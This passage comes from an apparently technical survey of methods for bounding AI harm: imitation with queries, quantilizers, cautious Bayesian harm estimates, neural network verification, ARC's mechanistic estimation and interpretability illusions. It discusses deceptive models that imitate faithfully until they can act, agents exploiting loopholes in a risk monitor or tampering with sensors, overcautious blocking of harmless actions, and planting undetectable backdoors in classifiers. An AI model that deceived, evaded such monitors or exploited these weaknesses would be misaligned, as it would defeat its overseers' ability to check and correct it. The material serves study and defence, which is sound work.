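So while the true model of the demonstrator is among the top models, the agent is never more likely to take an action unaided than the demonstrator would be. Let w be the prior weight of the true model. If that model generates the demonstrations, the reciprocal of its posterior weight doesn't rise on average, and a positive quantity with this property has at most a probability δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ. The true model's posterior weight therefore always stays above δw with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ = α/w, this bound is α,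 which is enough to keep the true model among the top models, so it stays there with probability at least 1 − α/w.

The other half of the result limits how often the agent asks. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over the agent's whole life is at most

s = |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12).

The sum is finite, so requests for help become rarer over time, though they may never stop.

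Counting the times it asks, the agent can be up to 1 + θ times as likely as the demonstrator to take a given action. These factors multiply over many steps, so limiting θ limits how far outcomes can differ from those the demonstrator would have caused. Cohen and colleagues show that if an event has a very small probability p under the demonstrator, its probability under the agent in the first t steps is at most roughly t²s/(ln(1/p))³, plus the α/w chance that the true model drops out. This bound requires that people and the environment respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

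One test placed the agent in a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients. The demonstrator's recommendations follow one of 531,441 (3¹²) possible patterns, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly don't fit. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the agent asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. Only about 12,300 of the steps involved a recommendation, so the agent asked for help in about 4% of those.

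The theorems guarantee much less than this. If all the patterns start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The upper bound on the probability of a bad event is then below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause the event with probability less than one in 10^(10¹⁹), which is zero for practical purposes.

The prior weight w causes much of this. Since α must be smaller than w, s grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. If weights halve with each extra bit in a model's description, a demonstrator who takes ten more bits to describe raises s by a factor of about 10¹². Starting with a long run of demonstrations can raise the true model's weight quickly, but only if most of the wrong models' predictions differ from the true model's early on. Cohen and colleagues can't offer general guidance on estimating w. They also accept that realizability is infeasible in many settings, since a computer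 model of a person will always be somewhat wrong.

### Whether realizability helps if a deceptive model is easier to find

The forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presented this result in 2021 as a response to the well-known worry that training might produce a model with goals of its own. Such a model could imitate the demonstrator faithfully until it had a chance to do something else. It could also be simpler than the true model and have a million times as much prior weight.

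The idealized agent can still avoid harm in this case. As long as α is small enough to keep the true model among the top ones, the deceptive model can't cause a harmful action on its own. When the opportunity for harm arises, the two models' predictions differ, so the agent asks the demonstrator, whose reply counts against the deceptive model. However, a smaller α also means the agent asks more questions about everything else.

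The argument works only if the agent compares all the models. Realizability puts the true model in the class, but a practical learner has to search for good models, and the search may find only deceptive ones. If these all favoured the same harmful action, the agent would take it without asking. A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, another 2021 post, singles out this possibility. Even with a good objective, prior and data, an imperfect search leaves room for harmful subagents to manipulate the search. The commenter regards other supposed examples of the problem as signs that people have specified the wrong objective.

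The theorem still holds despite this objection, but its use is much narrower. Applying it to neural networks requires evidence that the search includes something close to the true model, which is a claim about gradient descent rather than the class.

### Staying close to what people would do

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits harm without declining or asking. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, quotes her example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would pick the plan with the highest score, even if the score ignores something important. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those a human trader might make, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

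Each plan is then at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For any cost function that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

This is the density-ratio bound again, with B = 1/q. If q = 0.01 and one human plan in a million would crash the market, at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's plans would crash it. If the human plans have an average hidden cost of $5, the quantilizer's plans average at most $500. The bound holds even if nobody writes the cost function down, so it covers harms the designers never thought of.

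Lowering q improves the expected score but weakens the guarantee in proportion. No other method that keeps each plan's probability to at most 1/q times its base probability can get a higher expected score. The bound is tight when all the plans that crash the market are among the top 1%, which is plausible if crashing the market is profitable.

The protection weakens with repeated use. Running ten thousand plans a day, each at the maximum crash risk, would cause one crash a day on average. The quantilizer also has to rank complete plans, because if it picks each step of a ten-step plan separately, the whole plan can become 100¹⁰ times as likely as it was for the human trader.

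A quantilizer doesn't assume realizability, but it does need a base distribution, which in practice would probably be a model trained to imitate people. If that model imitates people badly on unfamiliar inputs, the guarantee is relative to the model's faulty imitation, not to what people would have done.

### A cautious estimate of harm

A separate system could estimate the risk of each action an agent proposes and block the dangerous ones. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could be wrong, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of harm is always at least as high as the right member's.

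The main bound leaves out theories that have become too implausible. It selects the top theories by the same rule as the imitator, with α smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm among these theories is at least the true probability of harm, at every time and for every action. This holds even if the observations are not independent. If they are independent, a related result lets the system use only the theory with the highest product of weight and estimated harm. That result applies only after a sufficient but unspecified amount of data.

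Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of one in a thousand and δ is 0.05, so that α must be below 0.00005. Take α = 0.00004. Three theories remain, with weights of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and the risk of an action under each is 0.1%, 2% and 60%, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.3%, but the cautious estimate is 60% because the least likely theory passes the test. The system would block an action that is probably harmless.

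Bengio and colleagues measured this overcaution in a simulated game. In each episode, an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, with 1,024 possible theories of the rewards. A reward above a certain size caused an explosion that ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes with a small α, there were few explosions, but the system blocked nearly every action and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the system blocked little and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The threshold for blocking also matters, since allowing a 10% risk at each of 25 steps can lead to an explosion in about 93% of episodes.

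The method also partly addresses the problem of faked camera footage. One theory could define harm as what actually happens, and another as what the sensors record. Their predictions are identical until something interferes with the sensors, so data alone can't separate them. But with a small enough α, both theories probably remain among the top ones. If the true theory counts interference with the sensors as harm, the system can block the first attempt.

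Exact weights are impossible to compute for rich theories, so a real system would use a neural network to estimate them. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting errors as an open problem, including the possibility that the agent learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites their bounds and proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it.

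### What each method assumes and gives up

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Usefulness given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect selective classification | True function in H, no label noise | No errors on any input | Every input on which fitting models disagree, possibly all new ones |
| "Knows what it knows" learning | True function in H, correct answers available on request | Accurate answers on adversarial inputs, with probability 1 − δ | Up to \|H\| − 1 answers for a finite class without noise |
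| Learning with rejection | True function in H and unchanged, unlabelled deployment inputs available | Wrong answers on at most 2ε* of deployment inputs | Few familiar inputs, perhaps all unfamiliar ones |
| Imitation with queries | True demonstrator in the class with prior weight above α, and available to help | Events the demonstrator makes extremely unlikely stay unlikely | The demonstrator's time, and any performance beyond the demonstrator's |
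| Quantilizer | A base distribution that rarely does harm | Expected cost at most 1/q times the base cost | Most of the gain from searching for the best plan |
| Cautious harm estimate | True theory in the class with prior weight above α/δ, weights computed accurately | True risk at most the estimate, with probability 1 − δ | Any action that a top theory considers dangerous |

Perfect selective classification has the strongest guarantee but also the most fragile, because it can be wrong everywhere if the true function lies just outside the hypothesis class H. The quantilizer's guarantee doesn't require knowing the true function, but it only limits risk to a multiple of the base distribution's risk, so it can't make a dangerous base distribution safe.

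Declining has another drawback that the table doesn't show. The pump still needs a setting while the controller waits for an operator. If the pressure is rising and nobody replies in time, keeping the current setting may be as harmful as choosing the wrong one. Anyone who relies on abstention therefore needs a fallback that is safe in every situation where the system might decline, and the training data provide the least information about those situations.

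## Proving or estimating what one trained network does

A trained network's weights determine its output for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, so its behaviour on those inputs can be calculated. The no-free-lunch theorems limit what anyone can infer about unseen inputs from the training data alone, but an inspector with the weights has more information than that. The patched model g′ and the safe model g fit the same examples, but they are different functions with different weights, so in principle the inspector can tell which one they have.

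Nineteen runs would show everything the pump controller does, but nobody can run a language model on every possible input, and ruling out very rare failures by random testing takes far too many trials. Doing better requires reasoning from the weights to prove or estimate how the network behaves across all inputs.

### What a verifier proves

Formal verification of a network starts with a condition on the inputs and a description of a bad output. A program called a verifier then searches for an input that meets the condition and produces the bad output. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

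*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take sensor data about the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and output either advice to turn or "clear of conflict". The team proved, for example, that the output is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. The proof covers every combination of readings in the specified range, including any unlike the training data.

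The difficulty comes from the activation functions. These networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute max(0, z). A ReLU passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Once a verifier has settled which of these two states each ReLU is in, the network is just a linear function, and standard methods can quickly decide whether a linear function reaches a bad output. For example, two ReLUs can compute

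max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

which always equals x. Proving this takes one case for positive x and one for negative x. In general, n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and each aircraft network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues' algorithm considers the two states of a ReLU separately only when it has to, and in their experiments it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

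No algorithm is likely to be fast on every network, because Katz and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-complete. They do this by translating a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into questions about networks. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true (1) or false (0), and a list of clauses that each contain three items. An item is a variable or its negation, and the puzzle asks whether some assignment makes at least one item true in every clause. If a clause has the items q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU can compute

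1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if any item is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up these values for n clauses can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. (Some extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

This is a worst-case result, and the networks that training produces may be easier to verify. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may be extremely long.

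### How large the verified networks are

An annual competition provides the best record of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 regular sets. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

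The largest network in 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, far more than the aircraft networks, which have about 13,000, but far fewer than a current language model. The vision transformer problem set used networks of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because its designers used fewer layers and attention heads to make verification feasible.

Parameter counts also make the progress look greater than it is, because most of the proofs are local. A typical proof shows that a network gives the same label to all of the infinitely many images within a small distance of one test image, so it covers only inputs close to one that was already available. Even local proofs take a lot of computation. One classifier, trained to make such proofs possible, labelled 85.4% of test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60.3% of the images against changes of less than 1%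 in pixel brightness, and 14.3% of its attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. The competition does include a set of control problems where the property must hold over the whole range of possible states, but those networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and six inputs.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, and an early prototype gave 955. The second-placed tool was largely written by an AI coding assistant. The organizers eventually want to require tools to output a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists. Errors can arise, too, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the computer running the network rounds its numbers.

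### The need for a formula for harm

A verifier can only check for a bad output that is defined mathematically. Such a definition is easy to write for "clear of conflict" advice at a given distance, but much harder for language. One set of problems in the competition concerns people who ask a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers generated rewordings of each question, converted every rewording into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then tries to prove that a small classifier classifies every point in the box as such a question. The proof covers neither rewordings that fall outside the box nor the much larger language model that turns sentences into numbers.

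A condition about consequences also requires a model of the world. Another set of problems concerns whether a controller keeps a drone stable. These problems represent the drone's motion with a small network trained to approximate it, so a proof of stability applies to the approximation, not necessarily to the real drone. Similarly, developers could train a second network to recognize harmful text and use it as the specification. They could then prove that the first network never produces anything the second one flags, but the second network's behaviour on unfamiliar text would depend on its own inductive bias.

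### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Local proofs give little information about how often a network fails overall. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its inputs. They shorten the proofs by first working out how the network operates.

Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. All the networks learned roughly the same method. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they would give a number one smaller, then copy the number that gets the most attention.

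Each proof has a general part and a specific part. The general part shows that a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure above the true accuracy, for any network of this architecture. The specific part is a run of that calculation on one network's weights, and the number of arithmetic operations in it serves as the length of the proof. The averages over the 151 networks were:

| Method | Operations | Proven accuracy |
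|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about groups of smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The method in the second row works because if one of these transformers is right on certain simpler inputs built from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original input. The method in the third row saves more work by grouping many of those simpler inputs and assuming the worst case for the whole group.

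A mistaken explanation of how the network works can weaken the bound but can't make it false, so the proof holds even if the human-readable explanation is wrong or isn't the only one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations, since better ones give tighter bounds from shorter proofs.

The bounds are still loose for safety purposes. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows an error rate of 4.7%, nearly sixty times the actual rate of 0.08%. Gross and colleagues trace much of the looseness to small, patternless approximation errors. One important matrix in the network, a product of several others, is almost entirely a single simple pattern, about 600 times as strong as the next one. If the proof simplifies each factor separately and assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the bound becomes worthless, although the real errors mostly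 cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, in which case the problem would be worse in deeper networks.

### Estimating instead of proving

Suppose a hundred errors are each +1 or −1. Their sum could be as large as 100, and a proof has to cover that case. If the signs are independent, the sum is usually around 10 in magnitude. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for this kind of typical-case reasoning. ARC, which funded their work, takes this approach.

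In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe the underlying principle, which is to treat two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they are related. A "heuristic estimator" would apply this principle to estimate a mathematical quantity, then revise its estimate as people supplied further arguments. The paper leaves open whether any estimator can accept all the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors.

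*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC published in 2026, describes how the organization hopes to use such estimates, though it gives one researcher's view and not that of ARC as a whole. The aim is to predict how often a network will do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen in a test. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a word the researcher admits has no clear definition. The main rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, a low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect a low average loss. The rule also applies to the network's parts, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples is no reason to expect one in general.

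He illustrates the idea with the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to 2^30 (about a billion).

Suppose we calculate λ for 1,000 random numbers and get +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480. The sum is 40, so the sampling estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04. This treats the other billion numbers as similar to the thousand in the sample.

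The mechanistic estimate relies on two heuristic assumptions instead:

- λ is +1 about half the time, so its average is roughly zero.
- The values for different numbers are uncorrelated, so learning one of them is no reason to change the guess for another.

Each number we haven't checked therefore contributes zero, and the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. If both assumptions are right, this estimate is typically off by about 0.00003, and the sampling estimate by about 0.03.

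Mathematicians can prove the first assumption but not the second, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem. If the assumptions were wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate. Suppose λ were +1 for 60% of the numbers. The true average would be 0.2, and a sample of 1,000 would make this obvious, but the mechanistic estimate would still be almost exactly zero. ARC conjectures that such a failure would have a structural reason (the no-coincidence principle). Someone could then find that reason and give it to the estimator as "advice".

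The same trade-off arises for a network. Suppose a controller does harm only when three internal signals are on together, and its weights imply that each is on for one input in a thousand. Presuming the signals are independent gives an estimated rate of harm of one in a billion, which would take billions of trials to confirm by testing. But if all three signals respond to the same kind of emergency, the rate could be one in a thousand. A good estimate therefore depends on finding that connection in the weights.

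### Matching what sampling can do

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Its average-case form is that, for any architecture and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. ARC's *AlgZoo* gives a version that allows advice and measures performance by mean squared error for a given amount of compute.

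The best evidence so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are networks of fully connected layers. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights on inputs from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The method starts with the inputs' cumulants, which are summary statistics that include the mean and variance. It then calculates the cumulants of each layer's values, layer by layer, without ever running the network. For wide networks, this gives more accurate estimates than sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC has since announced a public contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

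This result is impressive because sampling is the standard tool for such problems, but presuming independence is easier to justify when the weights are random. Training creates the kind of structure that makes the presumption fail. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes some progress on trained two-layer MLPs, and the post on random MLPs acknowledges that the method must handle trained networks to be useful in practice.

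The forum post *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that mean squared error is also a poor measure for rare catastrophes. Suppose a network fails on one input in a billion. An estimate from 1,000 samples has a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹², while guessing zero without looking at the network has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling beats this guess only after about a billion samples. An estimator could therefore match sampling on mean squared error and still be useless for a guarantee, which needs an estimate that is rarely far too low.

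### Why the inputs still need a prior

The single-network guarantee, R(g) ≤ τ, involves an average over the deployment distribution Q, which isn't in the weights. The MLP result avoids this problem by specifying Gaussian inputs. For a deployed chatbot, nobody can calculate from first principles how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. ARC accepts that this requires real data, and considers learning from samples acceptable here because training has heavily optimized the network's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimized the world's inputs in that way unless someone has tampered with the data.

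But a sample of inputs doesn't determine Q, so an estimator also needs a prior, meaning a range of possible distributions with a weight for each. Suppose a network fails whenever a certain measurement exceeds 4.75. If the prior allows only Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and 10,000 measurements average 0, the estimated failure rate is about one in a million. Uncertainty about the true average changes that estimate by only about 5%. Running the network on the same 10,000 inputs would almost certainly show no failures.

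But suppose that one input in 100,000 comes from a faulty sensor whose readings always exceed 4.75. The true failure rate is then about eleven times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 measurements came from that sensor. The mechanistic method removes the need for induction about the network, but it still requires induction about the inputs, including the very rare ones on which rare failures depend. Formal verification has an advantage over estimation here, because a proof that covers every input in a region needs no prior.

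### What an adversary can hide

Cryptography sets a limit that better algorithms can't overcome. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier with two labels. The company returns a classifier but keeps a secret key. For certain training methods, they prove that under standard cryptographic assumptions the company can arrange that

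- anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer, and
- no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one, even with the complete weights and the training data.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the classifier's size. The theorem covers the random Fourier features method, and a similar result holds for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For any other classifier, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the weaker result that an inspector who can only run the backdoored classifier can't feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original.

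Suppose an efficient verifier certifies a classifier's answer as stable under small changes to the input only when it is stable. It can't certify any answer from a backdoored classifier, because every input has a nearby one that reverses the answer. Since it can't distinguish backdoored classifiers from honest ones, it must also fail to certify almost every honest classifier of that type, however safe. The theorem therefore can't apply to training methods whose networks verifiers regularly certify, at least for changes of the size they certify. Developers might avoid the limit by choosing a method that produces networks that are easy to verify, though these networks would perform somewhat worse.

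ARC cites a more general threat, indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible. ARC describes it as a way to rewrite any program, including a neural network, so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs for each input. Reading the weights of an obfuscated network would then be no better than testing it. The formal definition is somewhat weaker. It requires only that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one a piece of obfuscated code came from.

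All these results involve someone deliberately hiding something. They don't show that ordinary training produces networks that are equally hard to inspect. But the belief that ordinary training doesn't produce such networks is a belief about which networks gradient descent reaches, and so about inductive bias.

### Watching the training run

ARC responds by proposing to inspect the network during training. Its estimator would follow the training run, record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, and use the record as advice. If the network learned a scientific fact that no human knew, the advice would contain that fact too, so a harmful plan that relied on it would raise the estimated risk. Developers would then train the network to lower the estimate, so the estimator must stay accurate even as the network is optimized against it. *Estimating the expected output of wide random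 MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) includes the same condition in its general conjecture, which is that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation procedure if it has the training trajectory or the selection process behind the weights.

Nobody yet knows how to write such advice. An ARC researcher says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

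Anyone observing a training run also has to check how its random numbers are chosen. In the theorem about random Fourier features, the dishonest company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in how it picks the random numbers. An observer who checked the data and every step of the algorithm would find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, so that one honest server would be enough. Another defence is to add noise to each input before it is classified, which can disable a backdoor without finding it. This works only if the customer knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs.

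A guarantee about a single network was attractive because it didn't seem to depend on how the network was produced. Under ARC's reply it does depend on that, though it still requires less than a guarantee about the training procedure. The developers need a full record of one training run, but they don't have to predict what other runs would produce. Anyone who receives only the finished weights doesn't have that record.

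## What interpretability has to assume about a network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a network operates from its finished weights alone, by translating its calculations into an algorithm that people can understand. If researchers could establish that a pump controller copies the request to the output and does nothing else, they would know what it does on a request for 0 without testing it.

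Researchers arrive at an explanation of a network by fitting it to observations, usually on a limited set of inputs. This is a learning problem too, so they need some inductive bias to choose among explanations that fit equally well. They have an advantage over someone with only the training data, because they can change a value inside the network and observe the effect on the output.

### How many explanations fit one network

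Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network was small enough that they could search the possible explanations almost exhaustively.

They began by looking for circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons and connections. They found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly after they deleted everything outside the circuit. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

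They also did the reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One way to compute XOR of a and b is to compute "a OR b" and "a AND b", then output 1 if the OR is true and the AND is false. To test whether certain neurons hold the value of "a OR b", researchers run the network on one input, swap in those neurons' values from another input, and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0, replacing the OR with its value for a = b = 0 should change the output from 1 to 0. The share of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. The team tested two algorithms. Both reached 100%, and there were 159 different ways in total to match them to the network's neurons.

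The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the team counted only the sparser circuits. None of the networks had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

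Having many explanations need not be a problem. XOR on clean bits has only four possible inputs, and all 45,543 readings give the right output on each. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But a guarantee requires predictions about deployment inputs, so it is a problem if explanations agree on every tested input and disagree on others.

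Suppose a controller has two pathways that can each shut down the pump, one driven by pressure and the other by temperature, and that pressure and temperature always rise together in the tests. A circuit containing either pathway alone reproduces every shutdown, but the two circuits make different predictions when pressure is high and temperature is normal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that, for parallel pathways like these, also intervening on single components makes the explanation unique. These interventions rule out wrong explanations, much as a training request for 0 ruled out the unsafe controllers.

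An auditor could also accept that several explanations may fit the network, rely on a prediction only if they all agree on it, and abstain otherwise. But that requires the true explanation to be among the candidates, and nobody can list the candidates for a large network.

### Alternative explanations in language models

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for the same problem in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered questions that take two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons to the values they have when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as France, to the correct one. Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect.

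The 12 neurons in a demonstration like this may not work as a unit. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. This is a single-author preprint, and Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the model's scores for the two answers without checking what text the model would produce.

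Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how setting neurons to zero can mislead researchers about what such groups represent. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. The effect carried over to new questions. But the selected neurons had nearly the same values for every question, and replacing those values with ones from other questions changed almost nothing. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular city.

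Findings about circuits also depend on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits in five language models. Circuits made of large components are consistent but largely the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but inconsistent.

Anyone given an explanation as evidence of safety should therefore ask how it would differ if the researchers had made other reasonable choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven such choices and traces their effects through to a statement for a regulator. The resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so they differ in more than how they are described.

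### How much work linearity does

A network may spread one variable over many neurons. To find it, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's values into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates between two runs, convert back, and check the output. They usually allow only linear maps because they assume that networks store information along directions in the space of possible values.

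Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some restriction on the map, this test can match any network to any algorithm. Their theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can,
- different inputs always produce different values in every layer,
- some setting of each layer's values produces each possible output,
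- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

The middle assumptions help explain why this works. They allow the map to perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. If each input leaves a distinct trace in a layer, a complex enough map can recover the input from the trace and calculate whatever the algorithm needs. And if every output has a layer setting that produces it, the map can convert the swapped coordinates into a setting that produces the output the algorithm requires.

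The demonstration used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. With a flexible nonlinear map, the supposed algorithm matched even models with random weights almost perfectly, although they had learned nothing. With linear maps, the match followed the models' real ability much more closely during training. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

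Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. There is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and researchers who allow only linear maps may miss that information. If they allow any map, a perfect score is uninformative. They have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

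### When linear maps mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linearity isn't enough to prevent the problem. Its example is a language model with one added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. Nothing else in the model uses this neuron. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

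A linear map can make gender appear to control the verb. (The numbers here are only an illustration.) Let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and let n be negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural one. Use the coordinates

u = g and v = n − 2g.

For a sentence about one man, g = −1 and n = −1, so u = −1 and v = 1. If we replace u with +1, its value from a sentence about a woman, and keep v the same, converting back gives n = v + 2u = 3, so the verb becomes plural. The model never uses g, so the swap changes the verb only because of the connection the map creates between gender and the verb.

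The team proves that a misleading linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs well enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In real models, they found misleading maps that were only slightly more flexible than rotations. In one model, swapping the subject's gender changed whether the verb was singular or plural, which doesn't happen in English.

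Another of their cases is more troubling because the explanation was plausible. Someone adding 27 and 64 by hand carries a one, and researchers had proposed that language models also use a variable for the carry. If so, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The team found a map for Llama-3.1-8B that passed this kind of test. But when they removed the two dimensions the map relied on, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use those dimensions, but not proof, because a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

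Researchers disagree about when to call such a result an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that an earlier definition would count some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the cases found in practice to how the critics trained and evaluated their maps. Sutter and colleagues' criterion is whether the map joins directions that are causally unrelated in the model, but they acknowledge that causal independence is difficult to define for a neural network.

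The philosophical reply in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem about unrestricted maps. On this view, even a complicated map gives real control over the network, so the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. But a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new circumstances. That is the right standard for a guarantee, and the unrestricted maps failed a simple version of it, since their accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences.

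### Explanations that fail on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation has to leave something out, or it would be as complicated as the network. Researchers often decide what to leave out by looking at familiar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when the inputs change.

Researchers trained small transformers to predict each closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. They then simplified the part of the network that determines which earlier brackets it attends to, by keeping only the few dimensions that varied most over 1,000 training sequences. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but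 the simplified model often disagreed with it.

In this case the simplification made the network look worse at unfamiliar inputs than it was, but another simplification made it look better. The second simplified model attended only to the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading attention over several. It closely matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. For a safety guarantee this is the dangerous kind of error, because an auditor who studied the simplified model would expect the network to handle deep nesting better than it does.

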